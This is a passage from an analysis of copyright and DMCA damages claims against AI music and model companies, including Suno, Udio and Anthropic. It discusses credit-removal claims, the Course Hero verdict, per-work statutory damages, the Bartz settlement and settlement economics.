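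The ruling gives Reservoir a model for its own claim, because a company that deliberately chooses a tool that removes credits can't easily call their removal an accident. Gerencia's complaint similarly alleges that one of Bright Data's tools leaves out the headers and footers of web pages, where credits often appear, and that choosing to exclude them is the same as choosing to remove the credits. Equating the two goes too far, because engineers also exclude headers and footers to get rid of menus and advertisements. Reservoir would need evidence that Suno knew it was losing credits as well.

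Suno might also deny that it removed anything. On a streaming service, the songwriter's name is often on the page and not in the audio file, so a program that saves only the audio leaves the name where it was. Reservoir's own evidence could help Suno, because the leaked workflow allegedly saved more than two million artist records, which suggests Suno kept at least some information about who performed the music. But a performer's name doesn't identify a song's writer or publisher, and Reservoir's claim is about compositions.

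A broad fair use ruling would probably defeat this count. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors also accused Meta of stripping copyright notices from their books. Two days after ruling that the training was fair use, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that claim because Meta couldn't have removed the notices to conceal infringement if its training wasn't infringement. Reservoir could try to avoid that result by showing that the missing credits helped conceal something else, such as unlawful downloads or generated songs that copy its lyrics.

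### The Course Hero verdict

A Connecticut jury's verdict in March 2026 showed that removing credits can be expensive. Post University had sued Learneo, the company behind Course Hero, a website where students share study materials and where users had uploaded the university's syllabi, assignments and exams. According to Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026), the jury heard evidence that Course Hero removed the university's copyright information, added its own logos and copyright notices, and charged for access.

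The US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Judgment* (2026) breaks down the award:

| Claim | Violations | Per violation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding false copyright information | 1,458 | $25,000 | $36.45 million |
| Removing or altering copyright information | 1,557 | $25,000 | $38.925 million |
| Copyright infringement | n/a | n/a | $114.85 |

The DMCA damages were more than 650,000 times the copyright damages. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *$75.3 Million Jury Verdict Reinforces Urgency of Protecting Teaching Materials* (2026) reports that only five of the documents had copyright registrations, and that the jury based the $114.85 in copyright damages on what Course Hero earned per document. The jury awarded the maximum for each DMCA violation even though the financial loss was tiny.

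The number of violations affected the damages even more than the amount per violation. *Post University IP Trial Wraps With $7.4B Damages Claim* (Steele, 2026) reported that the university's expert told the jury there were nearly 300,000 violations, worth more than $7.4 billion. The jury found 3,015, about 1 percent of that number.

Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) suggests that a major DMCA verdict, almost certainly the one in the Course Hero case, could indicate what is to come in AI litigation. The verdict is a better guide to the possible size of an award than to Reservoir's chances of winning one. Course Hero put its own name on other people's documents and sold access to them, which is easy for a jury to understand and dislike. Reservoir, by contrast, accuses Suno of removing credits while preparing training data that the public never saw, and Reservoir hasn't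 brought a claim for adding false information.

The award may not last, because Learneo has asked the judge to overturn the verdict for lack of evidence that it had the required knowledge and intent (BYU Copyright Blog, *Movement in Post Case*). Weld (2026) reported in May that Learneo also wants a new trial or a smaller award (*Course Hero Operator Wants 'Whopping' $75M IP Verdict Cut*). Judges don't always grant such requests. In April, a North Carolina judge left in place a $4 million DMCA verdict against an equipment service company (Weld, 2026, *NC Judge Won't Undo $4M Philips Copyright Verdict*).

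### Collecting more than once for the same song

Reservoir seeks up to $177,500 per song across the three counts. The labels are also seeking circumvention damages on top of $150,000 per recording, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno*.

Courts can generally award damages for both infringement and DMCA violations because they are different acts. Suno could have copied a song without bypassing any protection, or bypassed a protection without keeping a copy. The rule of one award per work covers only "infringements", so it doesn't limit DMCA awards. In *Agence France-Presse v. Morel* (2014), a New York judge let a photographer keep $1.2 million for infringement of eight pictures of the Haiti earthquake and another $20,000 for DMCA violations.

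Reservoir couldn't collect the same actual loss twice, so if it chose actual damages on every count and its only loss was a license fee, it would get that fee once. Statutory damages don't depend on a proven loss, so the overlap is harder to identify. Suno's best response would be to ask the jury for a lower amount on each count, arguing that all three punish it for building one dataset.

### Why unregistered works matter here

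An owner who never registered its songs may be able to get statutory damages only under the DMCA. Gerencia could receive up to $20.075 million for its 730 unregistered works, assuming one violation for bypassing protections and one for removing credits per work. Section 1203 also lets a court award attorney's fees to owners who can't get them for infringement. Without those fees, an independent musician with a few songs might not be able to afford a lawsuit.

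Congress wrote no registration requirement into section 1203, so these claims let owners avoid section 412, which was supposed to make statutory damages a reward for prompt registration. Suno can reasonably object that this undermines the policy behind section 412. Owners still have to prove more than copying, and some have failed. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI for removing credits from articles it used for training, but didn't claim copyright infringement. A New York judge dismissed their case in 2024 because they hadn't shown that missing credits in the training data caused them concrete harm. The same court allowed a similar claim by *The Intercept* to proceed.

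The DMCA counts serve partly to protect Reservoir against problems with its registrations. It could still seek up to $27,500 under the DMCA for each song registered too late.

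## What per-work damages do to other AI training suits

Like Reservoir, other copyright owners suing AI companies can multiply $150,000 by the number of works in their suits. That comes to about $40 million for 269 songs and about $9 billion for 60,202 recordings. This gives owners a strong reason to sue over more works and AI companies a strong reason to settle before a jury can set the amount.

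### The totals in other music suits

The table covers suits against Suno, its rival Udio and Anthropic. Totals marked "pleaded" come from complaints or from press accounts of them. Those marked "computed" are the number of works multiplied by $150,000. DMCA damages would be extra.

| Suit | Works | At $150,000 each | Basis | Status |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Labels v. Suno, first suit | 560 | $84 million | Computed | Motions that could decide it are due June 2027 |
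| Labels v. Suno, second suit | 60,202 | $9.03 billion | Computed | Suno asked for a pause in October 2026 |
| Reservoir v. Suno | 1,050 | $157.5 million | Pleaded | Filed October 2026 |
| Elvis Presley Enterprises v. Suno | 859 | $128.9 million | Computed | Filed November 2026 |
| Round Hill v. Suno | 500 | $75 million | Computed | Filed August 2026 |
| Gerencia 360 v. Suno | 444 | $66.6 million | Pleaded | Filed August 2026 |
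| Eight Mile Style v. Suno | 269 | $40.35 million | Pleaded | Filed and amended November 2026 |
| Sony v. Udio, first suit | 333 | $50 million | Computed | Filed June 2024 |
| Sony v. Udio, second suit | 30,117 | $4.52 billion | Computed | Filed July 2026 |
| Concord and others v. Anthropic, first suit | 499 | $74.9 million | Computed | Fair use hearing held October 2026 |
| Concord and others v. Anthropic, second suit | Over 20,000 | Over $3 billion | Pleaded | Dismissed November 2026, with permission to amend |
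| Sony and Warner publishers v. Anthropic | Thousands or tens of thousands | $1.5 billion for every 10,000 | Computed | Filed 2026 |
| Round Hill v. Anthropic | 500 | $75 million | Computed | Filed August 2026 |
| Reservoir v. Anthropic | 853 | $128 million | Computed | Filed October 2026 |

The $84 million figure for the labels' first suit is probably a little high because it counts all 560 recordings in the original complaint. Warner's labels were among the plaintiffs, but Warner has since settled, so its recordings presumably no longer count.

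Two of the newest suits concern music associated with Elvis Presley and Eminem. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the owners are demanding hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages. *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) puts the number of works in the Presley suit at 859, including some that aren't Presley's, such as Chubby Checker's "Let's Twist Again". ChatGPT-6 wrote that analysis, so the figure deserves some caution, but it is consistent with Law360's description. The two suits would cover 1,128 works, which comes to about $200 million at Reservoir's $177,500 per song for all three counts.

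Eminem's publisher, Eight Mile Style, sued over 269 compositions, including "Lose Yourself" and "Stan", according to The Source's *Eminem's Publisher Sues AI Platform Suno for Over $40 Million* (2026). *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'* (Klein, 2026) reports that the publisher added 108 tracks less than three weeks later, but its total claim stayed at $47.7 million. That total is 269 times $177,500. Either the publisher hasn't updated the total or the 108 tracks are recordings of songs it had already listed. If they are separate compositions, they could add $16.2 million to the copyright claim.

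The publishers' claims against Anthropic are harder to total because some of their lists of works are open-ended. Hong (2026), in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, reports that Sony and Warner's publishers say their suit covers at least "thousands if not tens of thousands" of songs. The publishers are also suing two Anthropic founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. If the founders are jointly liable with the company, their own money is at risk, but the number of awards doesn't increase.

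### What Suno could afford

The seven suits against Suno in the table cover 63,884 works, so statutory damages could reach about $9.6 billion. The labels' second suit accounts for 94 percent of that total. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, the total would be about $48 million.

Suno raised $400 million in June 2026 at a $5.4 billion valuation, about six months after raising $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI music startup Suno AI raises over $400M* (2026). It had raised $125 million before those two rounds, according to Bloomberg's *AI Music Generator Suno in Funding Talks at $2 Billion Valuation* (2025). Suno has $300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Lazarus's *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (2026).

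Reservoir's $157.5 million is small relative to that valuation but equal to 39 percent of the June funding round. The funding round is a better guide to whether Suno could pay, because a valuation isn't cash. Investors priced Suno's shares on the assumption that it will stay in business, and the price would fall if a jury returned a very large verdict. Suno has presumably also spent some of the money it raised.

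In the labels' second suit, damages could bankrupt Suno at a lower amount per recording than some juries have awarded. About $12,900 for each of the 60,202 recordings would equal the $775 million Suno raised in the three funding rounds. Even the $9,250 per song that the first jury awarded against Jammie Thomas-Rasset would total $557 million.

Hong reports that Sony and Warner's complaint cites a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic, the company's target for its stock market listing. A $3 billion award would be 0.15 percent of that. The statute sets the same range of damages per work for both companies, so a total that would barely affect Anthropic's value could put Suno out of business.

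### Starting with a sample

When the labels sued Suno and Udio in June 2024, they listed only a few hundred recordings in each case. They say they had to use a sample because neither company would reveal what it had trained on. Even a plaintiff that knows what was used can benefit from suing over a sample, because it can choose famous works with good paperwork, avoid checking the ownership of tens of thousands of others, and get to the fair use question sooner.

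Once the labels had access to Suno's training data, they searched it with Audible Magic, a service that recognizes recordings by their sound. On May 21, 2026, they asked to add 61,026 recordings to the suit, which they called "only a small fraction" of the matches, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. Complete Music Update (2026) calculated that the addition would have raised the potential damages from $84 million to more than $9.1 billion.

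Suno complained that the labels were following the "standard playbook of aggregate music rightsholders", who sue over a few works and then expand the list when discovery is nearly over. It argued that checking so many recordings would delay a ruling on fair use. The labels blamed Suno for the delay because it had withheld its data. Both complaints seem reasonable, since the labels couldn't search data they didn't have and Suno had spent two years preparing to defend a case about 560 recordings.

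Judges refused to expand either case. On June 29, Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York rejected Sony's request to add 30,442 recordings to its suit against Udio. He said Sony could seek damages for all its works, but "there is no requirement that it be done in this lawsuit". Sony soon filed a second suit. On August 18, Judge F. Dennis Saylor in Massachusetts turned down the labels' request to expand their case and suggested a separate, related one, PayAuthors reports. The labels filed it a month later.

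The orders therefore delayed the larger claims without reducing them much. One of the second suits covers 60,202 recordings instead of the proposed 61,026. The other, against Udio, covers 30,117 instead of 30,442, and Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026) still puts the potential damages in that case above $4.5 billion.

Saylor had said that he could pause a parallel case until he ruled on fair use, and Suno relied on this in October when it asked him to pause the second suit. If he agrees, Suno can defend training in a case worth at most $84 million before anyone assesses damages for the other 60,202 recordings. But Suno has much more than $84 million at stake in the first case, because Universal and Sony are plaintiffs in both suits and a final ruling on a shared issue would generally bind both sides in the second. If Suno loses on fair use, it will have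 little time to settle before the labels use that loss in the $9 billion case.

The lists could still grow. In its second suit, Sony says it found "hundreds of thousands" of its recordings in Udio's training data, and it reserves the right to add more (Sony Music Entertainment's *Complaint* (2026)). If it sued over 200,000 recordings, the maximum statutory damages would be $30 billion.

Round Hill has said from the start that it plans to expand its cases. It calls its 500 compositions "a prioritized representative bellwether" and may add ten thousand or more works, according to Music Business Worldwide. It predicts that each case could reach $1 billion, which would take about 6,667 works at the maximum of $150,000 each. Round Hill says it owns or controls, at least in part, 14,364 compositions and 16,873 recordings, which is enough to choose from. But it may hold only a share of some of them,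 and it would have to prove ownership and timely registration for each work it adds.

Eligibility rules differ for sound recordings made before February 15, 1972, which federal copyright law didn't originally protect. Under the Music Modernization Act of 2018, their owners can get statutory damages by filing a schedule of the recordings with the Copyright Office instead of registering them. Sony says it has done this for every pre-1972 recording in its second suit against Udio. The labels' second suit against Suno also includes such recordings.

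A longer list of works gives a defendant more to dispute. In its answer to the labels' second suit, Suno pleaded that some registrations are invalid, that some claims are too late, and that it had licenses for some recordings, according to PayAuthors. Defeating 1 percent of the claims would lower its maximum damages by about $90 million, enough to justify extensive research into old contracts. Suno also pleaded innocent infringement, which can reduce damages to $200 per work, or $12 million for the whole second suit. But it would struggle to convince a jury that it had no reason to think it needed permission for major-label recordings.

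### How seven million books became 482,460 works

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how a few plaintiffs can seek damages for hundreds of thousands of works without listing them all themselves. If each of the three authors who sued had owned five eligible books, they could have won at most $2.25 million together, at $150,000 per book. But they also asked to represent the owners of other books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, which came to more than seven million copies.

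On July 17, 2025, Judge William Alsup certified a class covering books in two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. About three weeks earlier, he had ruled that training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. He refused to certify a class for a third collection, Books3, or for the printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned.

Each book had to meet several conditions:

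- It had an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifying numbers that publishers and Amazon use.
- The owner had registered it with the Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The owner had also registered it before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication.

The condition about downloading follows the section 412 rule for statutory damages. The five-year limit also meant that every book's copyright was presumed valid. Without that presumption, the court might have had to consider hundreds of thousands of copyrights individually.

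After the parties removed duplicates and ineligible books, 482,460 works remained, about 7 percent of the number of pirated copies. Multiplying $150,000 by all seven million copies would have given a ceiling of $1.05 trillion, most of which the class could not have recovered. Any estimate that multiplies $150,000 by the size of a training dataset may overstate damages for the same reason.

Even so, the class could have received between $362 million and $72.4 billion if Anthropic lost and couldn't prove that its infringement was innocent. If the infringement wasn't willful, the maximum was $14.5 billion. Alsup had scheduled the trial for December 2025, less than five months after certification. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal the certification, saying that it faced hundreds of billions of dollars in potential damages. That estimate was too high for the final list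 of works, but an average award of about $27,000 per book would still have used up the $13 billion Anthropic had just raised.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic and the authors announced a settlement in late August 2025 and filed the terms on September 5. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, and about $3,000 more for each work beyond the first 500,000 on the list of covered works. Alsup at first declined to approve the deal because he wanted a final list and a clearer claims procedure. He gave preliminary approval on September 25.

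The settlement required Anthropic to make four payments into a fund: $300 million within days of preliminary approval, $300 million within days of final approval, $450 million within a year of preliminary approval, and the last $450 million within two years. At least $750 million had therefore come due by the end of September 2026. The fund also covers lawyers' fees and the cost of running the settlement, so owners get less than the full amount.

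Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, but not its models. It certified that it had not trained any commercially released model on those datasets, according to Music Business Worldwide. The settlement covers only what Anthropic had already done and doesn't license future training on the books. Authors can still sue over anything Claude generates.

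Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,460 gives about $3,109 per work:

| Comparison | Per work | The settlement as a share of it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | 415% |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | 10.4% |
| Willful maximum | $150,000 | 2.1% |

Anthropic therefore paid roughly four times the statutory minimum per work for ordinary infringement, and about one-fiftieth of the maximum. This is a low rate for a company that had already lost its fair use defense for the pirated library. But the number of works made the total large, and the plaintiffs would have risked years of appeals by going to trial.

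At the same rate, Reservoir would get about $3.3 million for its 1,050 songs, and Universal and Sony would get about $187 million for the recordings in their second suit against Suno.

These figures are poor predictions of what Suno would pay. Unlike Anthropic, Suno has not lost on fair use, which would justify a lower rate. Its alleged downloads came from YouTube and other services, not from pirate libraries, which might also lower the rate. But Reservoir chose its songs, and a list that includes "Ring of Fire" and "Both Sides Now" is likely to be worth more per work than half a million books of every kind.

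A plaintiff suing over fewer works can also hold out for a higher rate per work. At $50,000 per book, Anthropic's settlement would have cost it $24 billion. At the same rate per song, Suno would pay Reservoir $52.5 million, which would be painful but possible. A settlement with Reservoir would probably also include a license for future training, as Warner's did, so the price would cover more than past copying.

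### A formula for the expected award

A simple way to estimate what a claim is worth is to multiply three numbers:

Expected award = chance of liability × eligible works × likely award per work

The chance of liability includes the chance that fair use fails. The likely award is an average that accounts for the chance that the jury won't find willfulness. The table uses two sets of invented inputs, one favorable to Suno and one favorable to the owners.

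| | Favorable to Suno | Favorable to the owners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of liability | 25% | 60% |
| Likely award per work | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| Reservoir's eligible songs | 900 | 1,000 |
| **Expected award to Reservoir** | **$675,000** | **$30 million** |
| Eligible recordings in the labels' second suit | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| **Expected award to the labels** | **$37.5 million** | **$1.8 billion** |

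The high estimate for Reservoir is 44 times the low one, and most of the difference comes from the award per work. Even the high estimate is less than a fifth of $157.5 million. The low estimate, $675,000, is probably less than the cost of taking the case through trial, so Suno might settle for more than that to avoid the legal bills. It might also have to pay Reservoir's attorney's fees if it lost.

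The expected award is less informative for the labels' suit because Suno wouldn't pay an average. On the assumptions favorable to the owners, it would have a 40 percent chance of owing nothing and a 60 percent chance of owing $3 billion, which it almost certainly couldn't pay. Sixty thousand separate disputes might produce both wins and losses, but a single ruling on fair use could decide the question for nearly every recording, so a larger number of works doesn't spread this risk.

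The labels also can't collect more than Suno has. Once a likely award exceeds that, adding more works raises the award but not the amount they could expect to receive. More works may still help if Suno goes bankrupt, because a plaintiff with a larger judgment usually gets a larger share of the assets. If the labels won billions first, a $30 million judgment for Reservoir might be worth very little.

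### Settlements and licenses

Warner's November 2025 settlement with Suno included a license. MLex's *Warner Music, Suno reach licensing agreement to settle US copyright claims* reports that the settlement also required changes to Suno's service in 2026, including to downloads. As part of the deal, Suno bought Warner's concert-discovery service, Songkick, according to Lazarus. Universal and Warner both settled with Udio in late 2025.

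Suno probably made its deal more to end the risk that the labels would add works later, and to get licensed music for its new models, than to avoid damages for the works already listed. Universal, Sony and Warner together could then have won at most $84 million in that suit. Bloomberg reported that October that settling with the major labels could let Suno operate more freely.

Universal and Sony, the remaining labels, tried to make their claim against Suno much larger by adding 61,026 recordings. Their licensing talks with Suno had stalled by then, according to Music Business Worldwide, and they may have wanted the longer list partly to restart the talks on better terms. Suno kept fighting, and by early December no settlement with either label was publicly known.

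Future royalties may matter more to Suno than damages for past copying. Lazarus reports that Suno's users generate 7 million tracks a day and that Udio has reportedly agreed to give the music industry a cut. If Suno paid 10 percent of its $300 million annual revenue in royalties, it would pay $30 million a year, as much as the high estimate for Reservoir's one-time award, though it would have to divide that among many owners. A label might therefore accept modest damages in return for a good royalty, and Suno might prefer to pay larger damages once to keep the royalty low.

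Licensing also creates evidence for copyright owners who don't have a deal. Sony uses Udio's licenses against Udio, much as Reservoir uses Suno's against Suno. An AI company that signs its first license reduces its future risk but may weaken its fair use defense for earlier copying. This gives it a reason to settle with many owners at about the same time, or with none.

*Bartz* also encouraged other plaintiffs to focus on how AI companies obtained their data, because Anthropic's payment to settle a very large claim showed that similar claims might pay. Shortly after the settlement, the labels asked to add a claim that Suno had taken recordings from YouTube unlawfully. The judge refused to let Concord and its fellow publishers add piracy claims to their first suit against Anthropic, so they filed a second in January 2026. Round Hill quotes Alsup's ruling in its claims against both Suno and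 Anthropic, and alleges that Suno "has engaged in the exact same conduct".

### Investors and disclosure

The threat of damages hasn't stopped investors from funding Suno. The company announced a $400 million funding round on June 3, 2026, thirteen days after the labels asked to raise their maximum claim above $9 billion. Its valuation had more than doubled in seven months, according to Lazarus. The investors may have agreed on the price before the labels' request, but they had known about the original suit for two years.

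The investors may still have accounted for the risk. If they thought Suno would be worth $6 billion without the lawsuits, and that the lawsuits had a 10 percent chance of making it worthless, they would value it at $5.4 billion. Outsiders can't tell how much they lowered the valuation for the lawsuits. When Lazarus asked Amy Wu Martin, who led Menlo Ventures' investment in Suno, what would happen if the company lost in court, she said only that "there's just a lot of conversations in the works". Investors can also accept risks that the company's employees couldn't tolerate, because investors can lose no more than they put in and usually own shares in many other companies.

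Suno is a private company, so it doesn't have to publish its assessment of the lawsuits. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe major legal proceedings. Under securities regulations, it can generally leave out a damages claim worth no more than 10 percent of its current assets, but it has to add together claims that raise largely the same issues. The amount of damages sought in a complaint can therefore affect whether a company tells investors about the case.

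Per-work damages have less effect on a defendant's accounts. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes the case and either gives an estimate or says that it can't make one. A range of $750 to $150,000 per work makes it easy to justify not giving an estimate. Anthropic, for instance, could have argued before the *Bartz* settlement that any estimate was guesswork, but afterward it owed a definite $1.5 billion.

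Reservoir's parent, a public company, generally can't count possible winnings from a lawsuit as income until it has essentially secured them. The $157.5 million is therefore unlikely to appear in its accounts before then.

### Whether the threat is too large

One objection to per-work damages in these cases is that they can force a company to settle even if it has a good defense. Suppose Suno had an 80 percent chance of winning on fair use, but losing would wipe out the company's entire value of $5.4 billion. Its shareholders could rationally pay up to 20 percent of that value, or $1.08 billion, to settle. That is more than Suno raised in its three funding rounds.

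*Bartz* gives this objection some support. Anthropic had a respectable argument that downloading books to train a model was fair use, since Meta had won with a similar one. Anthropic could have appealed after a trial, but a jury could first have awarded tens of billions of dollars, and Anthropic might have needed to post a very large bond to delay payment during the appeal. It settled, so no appeals court decided whether the downloading was fair use.

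Anthropic kept the defense it cared about most, however. The settlement left in place Alsup's ruling that training was fair use, and Anthropic now relies on that ruling against the music publishers. It paid to end the claim over pirated copies, on which it had already lost. The pressure to settle became severe when Anthropic faced a certified class, an adverse ruling and a trial a few months away. Large damages claims alone evidently aren't enough to force a settlement, since Anthropic is still fighting the publishers over potential damages in the billions of dollars, and Suno is fighting the labels over even more.

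Suno could face similar pressure from the independent musicians' class action if a court certifies a class. Certification might be harder than in *Bartz*, where the parties could match books to registrations using standard identifiers. Recordings have identifying codes too, but ownership of music is often divided, and the musicians would have to show that Suno copied each recording.

Copyright owners reply that without a serious threat of damages, AI companies would copy first and pay later. Reservoir argues in its complaint that "seeking forgiveness is clearly more profitable than permission", Music Business Worldwide reports. BMG argues in its complaint against Anthropic that copyright law doesn't let a company "infringe first and wait for artists and rightsholders to object". A company that copies without permission can release its product sooner. If the product succeeds, the company can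 pay the owners out of money it might never have made by waiting, and if it fails, there may be nothing left for them to collect.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement seems large enough to persuade the next company to buy its books. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought printed copies, scanned them and trained on the scans. At $30 per book, buying them would have cost about a hundredth of the settlement. Sony and Warner's publishers argue that the settlement was too small, and that Anthropic treats it as "just the cost of doing business". It was about 0.8 percent of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation at the time, and less than 0.1 percent of the $2 trillion the publishers cite. But this comparison assumes that Anthropic owes much of its value to pirated books, so the price of buying the books is a better benchmark.

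Buying a song download doesn't clearly give the buyer the right to train on it, so a court would need to know what a training license costs to judge whether $3,109 per song would deter an AI company. Suno's own licenses would be the best evidence, if a court orders Suno to produce them.
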